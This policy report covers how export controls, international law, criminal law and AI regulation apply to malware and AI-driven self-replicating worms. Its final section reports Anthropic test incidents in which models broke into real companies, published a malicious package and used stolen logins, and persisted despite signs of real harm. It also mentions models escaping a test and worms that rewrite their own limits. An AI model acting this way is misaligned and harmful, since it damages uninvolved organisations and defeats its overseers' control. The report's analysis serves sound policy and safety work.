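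Computers are easier to protect from malware that has been released than people are from a released pathogen. Copying a patch costs nothing, while a vaccine can take months to manufacture in bulk, and the owner of an infected computer can erase it and reinstall the software. A programmer can also limit a worm's effect to chosen machines, as Stuxnet's developers did.

Lin points out that drugs and vaccines reduce the harm a pathogen does, while most cyber defences only try to keep an attacker out. He names encryption as the one exception, since a thief cannot read encrypted files. Backups are surely another, as Maersk found after NotPetya.

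The most important difference may be political. There is a firm consensus that using biological weapons is wrong, but none about malware, partly because each state regards its own spying as useful and its rivals' as harmful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, so it relies heavily on the stigma against these weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. A similar ban on malware would start with the same weakness in enforcement and much less agreement behind it.

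An AI-driven worm is more like a pathogen than a conventional worm is, because it can change during an outbreak. Unlike a pathogen, which mutates by chance, the worm changes its methods in response to what has failed.

### What governments could still control

In 2016, Lin called the prospects for governing cyber weapons grim because the technology is everywhere, governments find it too useful to give up, most uses are too minor to provoke outrage, and people can acquire the skills in too many ways. None of these reasons has weakened since. However, they count most heavily against a general ban, and governments may still be able to control some of the things that the most dangerous malware needs.

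Patching can reduce the supply of usable exploits. It works like disarmament that does not need the attacker's consent, since it makes stored exploits useless against every updated machine. Software companies encourage patching by paying researchers who report vulnerabilities, though Lin could not tell how much this had reduced the supply of exploits. Governments can also report the vulnerabilities they find. The White House said in 2014 that this was in the national interest in most cases, but the public was considerably sceptical. At the time, the NSA was already using EternalBlue without having told Microsoft about the vulnerability it exploited.

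AI makes malware both easier and harder to control, because it helps software companies find and repair vulnerabilities but also helps attackers work out exploits from published patches.

Elite exploits like EternalBlue are rare and expensive enough for governments to consider controls on the brokers who sell them. These controls would not affect most attacks. Hakmeh (2026) observes in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that most still exploit old and familiar weaknesses. Controls on elite exploits might prevent another WannaCry but would do little against a worm like the one in Toronto, which relied on ordinary weaknesses.

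Skilled organisations are also scarce, especially those able to cause large and lasting damage. Lin argues that such damage is difficult to cause because targets differ, so attackers would have to build a separate attack for each type. This argument was good in 2016 but is weaker now that AI-driven worms can tailor their attacks and AI models do more of the work that once required a team of specialists.

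AI also creates control points that earlier malware did not have. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Governments could count the chips and require the developers of closed models to protect the weights, much as they guard nuclear material.

These controls would delay attackers more than stop them, because they do not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In mid-2026 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that includes Microsoft and Cisco, predicted in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos would be widely available within six to nine months. A delay of that length is useful only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

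### Export controls on intrusion software

The most direct attempt to apply weapons controls to code came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the agreed list through its own laws. Lin notes that for many years the list restricted some cyber defence technologies, partly because countries without them were easier to spy on. Members agreed to add attack tools in December 2013, and Lin dates the new entries to March 2014.

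The entries define intrusion software as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protective measures, and that also extracts data, alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The main entry controls systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, but not the software itself. Another entry covers equipment for the surveillance of internet traffic.

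Lin found that the controls cover the means of creating and delivering a hostile payload but not the payload itself, so a company could freely export destructive code if it left out the part that breaks in. He could find no explanation for the omission. The wording suits commercial spyware, whose customers buy a control system and use it to watch people's phones, but it fits worms poorly because a worm delivers itself and may need no operator after release.

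Security researchers objected strongly in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entries. Researchers often write an exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real, and this can meet the definition of intrusion software just as a criminal's exploit does. The entries also covered technology for developing such software, so a researcher might have needed an export licence before warning a foreign company about a flaw, and the company's customers would have remained exposed during the wait. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew because of the legal complications from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that paid researchers for vulnerabilities so that manufacturers could fix them.

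The United States dropped the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the software entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and added a further exception for most legitimate security work. These changes addressed much of the researchers' objection, but they did so by making exemptions depend on a person's purpose, which an official cannot determine from the code.

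There is little evidence that the controls reduced attacks. Lin cites VUPEN, a French company that sold vulnerabilities and responded to the controls by selling only to approved government agencies in approved countries. This shows that a company with a reputation and a known address may comply, but not that fewer exploits reached dangerous buyers. The effect of the controls also depends heavily on the government that issues the licence. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only in 2016, months after leaked files had revealed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments.

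Export controls could not have stopped WannaCry or NotPetya, whose creators had no reason to apply for a licence. The controls also exempt software that is already public, which would include an exploit posted online and probably an open-weight model. Customs officers can search a shipment of rifles, but the internet, Lin explains, was designed to carry data regardless of what it means. A government that wanted to stop malware at the border would have to inspect everyone's traffic, and China and Russia want similar powers to restrict news and other information they find objectionable.

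### The Pall Mall Process

Since 2024, Britain and France have tried a broader approach through the Pall Mall Process, which deals with commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. The trade body techUK (2025) includes vulnerability research, exploit development, malware creation and hacking as a service in this category. The process's methods include export control and trying to influence the governments that buy these capabilities.

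The Pall Mall Process produced its first result, a voluntary code for governments, in April 2025. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) recommends that governments license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and consider barring irresponsible sellers from public contracts. It also encourages governments and companies to secure their own systems so that hacking tools do not leak. Twenty-seven countries have signed the code.

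To avoid Wassenaar's mistake, the code states that export controls should not hinder legitimate security work. But it also suggests controls on researchers who have worked under government contracts, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy has warned that such provisions could lead to restrictive licensing of security research.

A set of guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under these, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Companies face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines, so any pressure will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including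 the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan.

Some campaigners wanted much more. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that civil society groups had pressed for mandatory technical kill switches. This demand is realistic for spyware that depends on the seller's servers, but it would be much harder to meet for code that runs on its own, as the makers of Stuxnet found. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, pointed to the more basic problem that nobody has a clear way to track what countries have done to carry out either document.

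The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament that found little sign of changed behaviour among the countries that signed the code. It found spyware companies or their infrastructure still present in seven of them, including the United States, France and Germany. Their presence alone does not breach the code, which allows regulated sales, and the signatories had had little time to change their laws. Some participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access to hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

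The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the companies taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, do not sell the kinds of services that have caused the most concern. Paulus (2025), in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, argues that the meaning of "responsible use" remains unclear, and that the code could help intrusion tools spread or push the market underground. She also notes that the code leaves out tools that states build for themselves, such as EternalBlue.

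## What the law says about states' autonomous cyber operations

No treaty deals specifically with hacking tools that states build for their own use. General international law applies to the use of these tools and makes no exception for software that acts without human approval. A state that releases a worm is responsible for what the worm does, even though nobody chose which computers it would infect.

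Governments disagree about many of the details. A group of international lawyers, convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, set out their reading of the law in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017). The manual is not legally binding, but many governments have since published their own views in response to it.

### Rules that apply in peacetime

Sovereignty gives each state authority over its own territory, including the computers there. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General said he could not derive a specific rule against cyber operations from sovereignty, apart from the ban on intervention. France, by contrast, said in 2019 that any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means can violate French sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual treats physical damage as a violation, but its experts could not agree about malware that merely sits on a machine. A foreign government's worm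 that lay dormant on 10,000 French computers would therefore probably be unlawful by France's standard and lawful by Britain's.

The ban on intervention is less controversial but narrower. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that intervention means coercing a state in matters it may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. A worm that locked a finance ministry's computers until the government changed a policy would violate the ban. NotPetya's victims outside Ukraine could hardly rely on this rule, because a worm that reaches a country by accident does not coerce its government.

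A state may also have duties when a worm released by someone else spreads from its territory. After mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that no state may knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Many European governments apply this duty of due diligence to computer networks, while the United States and Israel doubt that it binds states in cyberspace. Since the duty depends on knowledge, it would have had little effect during Slammer, which had infected most of its targets before any government knew of it. The duty could matter more with a slower worm, one that doubled every few days, because governments would have time to find out and act.

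### When a cyber operation counts as force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Under the usual test, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects resemble those of physical force, so an operation that wrecks machinery can qualify. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, which most governments regard as more serious than other uses of force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence.

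Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, and some of the Tallinn lawyers thought it amounted to an armed attack. NotPetya is a harder case because it caused enormous losses with little physical damage. The Dutch government has said it cannot rule out treating an operation with very serious economic effects as force. No state publicly claimed a right of self-defence against NotPetya.

If an autonomous worm that a state built for spying shut down a foreign power station by mistake, lawyers would disagree about whether the state had used force, because some think force requires intent. The state could still owe compensation for violating the other state's sovereignty.

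### The rules on attacks in wartime

The law of armed conflict applies once states use armed force against each other, and it then covers cyber operations connected with the fighting. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, so there is a good case that this law governed NotPetya. Iran and the states behind Stuxnet were not in a recognised armed conflict, and it is unsettled whether cyber damage alone can start one.

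Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Turkey have not ratified it, but customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states, binds them to its central rules on attacks:

- **Distinction** (Articles 48 and 52): attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
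- **Indiscriminate attacks** (Article 51(4)): an attack is unlawful if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if the weapon cannot be aimed at one, or if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the Protocol requires.
- **Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b)): an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
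- **Precautions** (Article 57): those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

Article 36 obliges states to check in advance whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

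### One worm with two different payloads

Suppose two states are at war and one wants to disable the computers that run the other's air-defence radars. It builds a worm that spreads through office computers until it reaches the radar computers. The planners expect it to infect 400 radar computers and 200,000 civilian machines. In the first version, the payload acts only after checking that it is on a radar computer. In the second, it wipes every machine it reaches. In the table, wiping a machine is assumed to count as damage.

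| Test | Payload acts only on radar computers | Payload wipes every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Met, if civilian machines keep working | Breached, because civilian machines get the same treatment as military ones |
| Indiscriminate attacks | Lawful, if the check is reliable | Unlawful, because nobody can limit the effects |
| Proportionality | Probably met | Almost certainly breached |
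| Precautions | Met, if the planners tested the check thoroughly | Breached, because a more selective payload was feasible |
| Article 36 review | Approval, with conditions | Approval only for isolated military networks, if at all |

The first version passes only if infection really is harmless. The Morris worm and Slammer had no destructive payload, yet they crashed computers and cut off networks just by copying themselves. If one in 10,000 civilian infections crashed a machine, the planners would have to expect about 20 crashes, and few lawyers would call that excessive in exchange for disabling an air-defence system. If one in 100 did, they would have to expect 2,000, and it would matter greatly whether any of those machines were in hospitals.

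On a closed military network, the second version would wipe only military machines and could be lawful. But a legal adviser would need strong evidence that the network was closed, because contractors' laptops can carry malware between a supposedly closed network and outside machines, as Langner argued they did at Natanz.

How long a weapon stays active also matters. The law does not require an attacker to be able to recall a weapon after launch, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while a worm can run for years. In that time the radar computers might pass to a civilian airport, or the war might end, and the worm would still attack them. Planners who set no end date for the worm would find it hard to show that they had taken every feasible precaution.

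An AI-driven version would be harder to approve, because Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan an attack, and they could not foresee which methods the worm would use. They could rely on the target check only if the worm could not change it. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote its own code several times.

### Whether infecting or disabling a machine is an attack

Most of these rules protect civilians only from "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The Tallinn lawyers took this to mean operations that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of the lawyers counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it would require replacing physical parts, and some also counted it if restoring it would require reinstalling the operating system.

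Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it is an attack under the law of armed conflict. Israel said in 2020 that loss of function alone does not make an operation an attack. France regards an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also regards any operation designed to disable a computer as an attack.

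Under all of these definitions, infecting a civilian computer would not be an attack if the computer kept working normally. The rules on attacks would therefore not prohibit the first version of the worm from passing through 200,000 civilian machines. The state using it would still have a weaker duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which applies to all military operations. Hospitals also have special protection from interference that falls short of an attack.

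The disagreement matters much more for the second version. Wiping 200,000 civilian computers would be an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's reading, but under Israel's it might not be an attack unless the planners expected physical consequences. The proportionality rule might therefore not apply.

### Whether data is a protected object

A related dispute is about worms that delete or corrupt files but leave the computer running. The Protocol protects civilian objects, but most of the Tallinn lawyers thought that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it, and Israel agrees. On this view, an army could delete a country's land registry without attacking a civilian object, as long as the deletion caused no injury or physical damage.

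France considers civilian content such as medical and bank records protected. The ICRC argues that losing such data can hurt civilians more than losing physical objects would, and that law meant to protect civilians should cover their data. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC raised the issue again at the United Nations in July 2026.

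The ICRC has the better argument about the purpose of the law. When diplomats wrote the Protocol in 1977, the obvious way to destroy an archive's records was to burn the archive down. But the Protocol's wording better supports Israel's position, and states have not agreed to change that wording.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon. It prescribes no procedure and does not require the state to publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to have a formal process. The article also covers only a "weapon, means or method of warfare", so an intelligence agency that develops an exploit for spying may see no need for a review. Somebody could still attach a destructive payload to the exploit later, as the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya did with EternalBlue.

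Software is difficult to review because its makers keep changing it. A new exploit may let a worm into machines the reviewers never considered. An AI-driven worm could also change its methods after release, so the reviewers would have to judge the limits on its behaviour instead of a fixed list of actions.

The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. A 2011 Air Force instruction extended legal review to cyber capabilities, including those that might not count as weapons. A statute requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees of Congress a quarterly summary of its legal reviews of cyber weapons and to notify them within 48 hours of using one.

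### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

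A worm would have trouble meeting that last requirement, but the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It gives no reason for this exclusion. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, gave one in his book *Army of None* (2018). Although he and his colleagues did not consider autonomous cyber weapons unimportant, they feared that including them would bring so many more officials into the negotiations that no policy would emerge.

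The United States already had a separate system for approving cyber operations. A classified presidential directive of October 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. A classified memorandum replaced it in 2018 and made it easier for the president to delegate such decisions to the defence secretary. None of the public rules, including the chapter on cyber operations in the Pentagon's law of war manual, sets a special test for software that chooses its own targets, although the classified ones may.

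Deleting the exclusion might change less than it seems. The directive also exempts from senior review certain autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" to equipment. The Pentagon could argue that most malware fits this description.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The debate that followed was mostly about drones and other armed machines. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended a clearer definition of a "specific target group" and guidance on AI agents that help plan operations, but did not discuss the directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities.

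The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the review has finished or whether the exclusion will remain.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, but they have dealt with cyber operations elsewhere. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes separate expert groups that work in completely different ways.

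On 4 September 2026 the experts on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible agreement. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines their description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Under their description, such a system combines weapons with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and the attack must be one that "results in loss of life".

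This wording does not mention cyber systems, but it does not exclude them. A worm that can only wipe office computers would probably not be covered, because it would not directly kill anyone. A worm that can stop ventilators or cause an explosion at a chemical plant might be covered, if states accepted that code can be a weapon.

Two clarifications by the group's chair, in a United Nations transcript of the meeting, would support including such a worm. The chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. He also said that it covers a system that makes its own choice within a class of targets, which he distinguished from a particular formation picked out by military staff. A worm programmed to attack every controller of a certain model would be choosing within a class.

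The experts do not appear to have had worms in mind, however. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention cyber systems and allows some types of system to be excluded later. Even so, a worm would struggle to meet several of its provisions. It would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also recommends limits on duration, area and number of engagements, a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction, and safeguards against a system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Stuxnet had an end date, but its developers could not recall it. An AI-driven worm that could rewrite its own limits would conflict with the recommendation on mission changes.

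Before the September meeting, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow the description. Turkey joined the consensus but said for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey added that states outside Additional Protocol I would carry out legal reviews only according to their own obligations.

A review conference of the treaty then agreed on 21 November that experts should spend two years developing rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The conference did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding or whether they will cover cyber systems. If the experts keep the September description, the rules will not cover most worms, and the convention applies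 only in armed conflict anyway.

### The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace

In 2015, a UN expert group wrote 11 voluntary norms on cyber operations, which the General Assembly endorsed. They are meant mainly for peacetime and add political commitments to existing law. Under the norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber activity, and should help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack when it asks. They should also report vulnerabilities responsibly, try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and not harm one another's computer emergency response teams.

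No norm mentions worms or autonomy. Under the closest one, states should not conduct activity, contrary to their legal obligations, that "intentionally" damages critical infrastructure. That wording helps a government whose worm spreads further than intended. Russia could say that it never meant NotPetya to reach an American hospital network, and it is unclear whether the norm covers damage that an attacker foresaw but did not seek.

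The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to all UN members, developed the norms further until July 2025. In its final report, the group recalled that states had agreed to be guided by the earlier reports, and passed the work to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism (OEWG, 2025). It has plenary sessions and two thematic groups, one on security challenges and one on helping countries build up their defences. At its organisational session, most delegations wanted to implement existing agreements instead of renegotiating them, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

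The UN Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia called for legally binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments have generally resisted such agreements, partly because they fear a treaty would give governments more power to censor information. The Global Mechanism could take up autonomous cyber operations, since its subject is security in the use of information technology, but its thematic groups have no specific mandate on autonomy.

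### Espionage and covert action

States use malware mostly for spying and sabotage outside armed conflict, where the rules on distinction and proportionality do not apply. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, but the Tallinn Manual concludes that the method used may be unlawful, for example if the malware damages the computers it enters.

Some governments could therefore consider it lawful for a worm to copy itself across a continent to steal documents from a few ministries. A Russian operation that the security firm FireEye uncovered in 2020 was similar, although it did not use a worm. Intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The officers then broke further into roughly a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The US government imposed sanctions and complained about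 the scale of the operation, but did not say which rule of international law the operation had broken.

Covert action is meant to change events abroad while hiding the responsible government's role. A government that denies involvement never has to defend the operation's legality in public. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged Stuxnet, so neither has explained why it considered the worm lawful.

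Domestic law provides some control. In the United States, the president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. But since 2018 a statute has classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which needs no such finding. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees when it uses a cyber weapon, unless the use is part of a covert action.

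## Rules for those who build malware and AI models that can hack

National criminal law applies to private individuals and companies that build malware, and their liability depends heavily on what they intended. Newer laws require some developers of AI models to assess whether their models could help people hack. Both sets of rules work poorly when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody asked it to attack, as happened several times in 2026.

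### What criminal law forbids

Most countries make it a crime to enter a computer without permission or to damage the data on it. They differ more on whether writing or supplying malware is a crime before anyone uses it.

| Law | Writing malware | Supplying malware | Releasing a worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | A crime if the author intends it for hacking | Also a crime if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for hacking | Up to 10 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases |
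| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act 1986 | Not a crime in itself | Not a crime in itself, though knowingly helping a hacker is | Usually up to 10 years for intentional damage |
| Budapest Convention 2001 | Members must ban it if the program is mainly for hacking and the author intends that use, but they may opt out | Same as for writing | Members must ban it |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime 2024 | Much the same as Budapest | Much the same as Budapest | Members must ban it |

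The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty with about 80 members, requires member governments to pass laws that match its terms. The United States opted out of the treaty's ban on making programs designed to damage data or systems, so its prosecutors usually charge malware authors with conspiracy or with helping someone else's crime. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, pleaded guilty in 2019 to two charges over banking malware he had written years earlier. The judge sentenced him to the time he had already served.

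Laws on malware depend on intent because a security tester and a criminal may use identical code. The Budapest Convention exempts authorised testing. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy.

The British rule on suppliers is unusually broad. Read literally, it could apply to a company that publishes an open-weight model while believing that criminals will probably use it to hack. Prosecutors do not seem to have applied the rule this way, and under their guidance they should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses.

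Under the British Act, a hacker's intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who deliberately released an AI-driven worm could not escape liability by arguing that the AI model had chosen the victims.

### The status of the UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and states can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth state or organisation ratifies it.

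The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* is probably a long way from taking effect. In mid-July 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 78 signatories, including the European Union, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia and North Korea have signed, although investigators attribute NotPetya to Russia and WannaCry to North Korea. The United States was not on the list.

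States can also narrow the convention's crimes when they join. Azerbaijan has declared that interfering with data will be a crime there only if it causes serious harm. A worm that altered a few files on each of many machines might not meet that test.

### When nobody intended the break-in

Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers but not to crash them, and the court held that intending to enter them was enough to convict him. A company whose AI agent hacks a stranger's server without instructions did not intend even to enter it. The agent cannot be guilty, since the law does not treat software as a person.

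Suppose an engineer asks an agent to collect statistics on hospital spending, and the agent breaks into a government website to get them. The British offence of unauthorised access requires the engineer to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. The American offences also require intentional access. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the engineer had watched earlier agents do the same thing and carried on, but knowing that a break-in might happen is not the same as intending one.

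The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply to such cases. Australia's Criminal Code can treat a corporate culture that tolerates lawbreaking as proof of a company's intent. But an employee, officer or agent must have committed the act, and an AI "agent" is probably not an agent in the legal sense. Victims might do better to sue for negligence, since they would have to prove only that the company was careless and that this caused their loss.

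### What AI developers must do

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's preamble lists offensive hacking and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider.

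A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must assess four risks for every such model, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, and must consider whether the model can replicate itself. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety work matched the code.

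California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

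SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Another attack like NotPetya would meet this threshold, but a break-in that exposed a few hundred database records would not. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting. None of the three laws appears to require a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's computers to tell that organisation. Ordinary breach-notification laws do not fill this gap. Lawmakers had no reason to expect intruders to report their own break-ins, so these laws usually place the duty to notify on whoever held the data.

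### The companies' own safety frameworks

The main AI companies also have their own frameworks, which link certain abilities to stronger safeguards. In the versions current at the end of 2025, they treated hacking more consistently than self-replication:

- **OpenAI** set two thresholds for hacking. A model reached the lower one, "High", if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. Self-replication was only a topic for research, with no threshold.
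- **Google DeepMind** had a threshold for models that would greatly help with damaging cyberattacks. Its first framework, in 2024, also had one for models that could obtain resources and run copies of themselves, but a later version dropped it.
- **Anthropic** had replaced its early threshold for self-replication with a checkpoint for general autonomy. It had committed itself to investigating hacking abilities but had no formal threshold for them.

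By then all three companies had thresholds for models that can automate AI research, so self-replication had become a secondary concern. Shortly afterwards, the Toronto, Palisade and Anthropic experiments of 2026 showed open-weight models carrying out parts of self-replication. The frameworks also focused on safeguards for models in use, but most of the 2026 break-ins happened in tests where companies had deliberately removed some of those safeguards.

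### Why these duties do not stop a worm on stolen machines

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted on its service between December 2025 and August 2026. The developer of an open-weight model cannot disrupt misuse of downloaded copies this way, and Guan and colleagues call central controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm.

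The law does not require anyone else to intervene. The owners of the infected machines do not know that a model is running on them, and whoever released the worm is already breaking the law. That person probably would not count as the model's developer either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

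Small models may also fall below the thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that did best at copying itself in Palisade's tests, would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 36 trillion tokens. That is a little over half the EU threshold and about 6 per cent of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to recognise the danger.

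Before a model is released, regulators can still usefully require its developer to test whether it could drive a worm. The results might persuade the developer not to publish the weights. But this requirement affects only future models, and only developers within the regulator's reach.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic found its first three cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs. A wider search in August found a fourth case.

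All four had the same cause. An outside partner, Irregular, had built exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because somebody had misconfigured them. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

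| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public library | 15 systems ran it, and the model used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
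| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The malicious package was available for about an hour before the library's security system removed it. It reached organisations that the model had not targeted, even though it did not copy itself and so was not a worm.

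The victims were told late mostly because nobody had been looking for such incidents. The earliest of the first three happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three by the next day. On 27 July it notified two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, but it could not immediately reach the third. The fourth incident happened in January and was not discovered for about seven months.

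Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models arguably had good reason to think the targets were simulated. It withdrew much of that account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

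This finding weakens the argument that better network settings would have solved the whole problem. Isolation would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic argues, but the models' behaviour would still be dangerous wherever isolation failed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to real systems.

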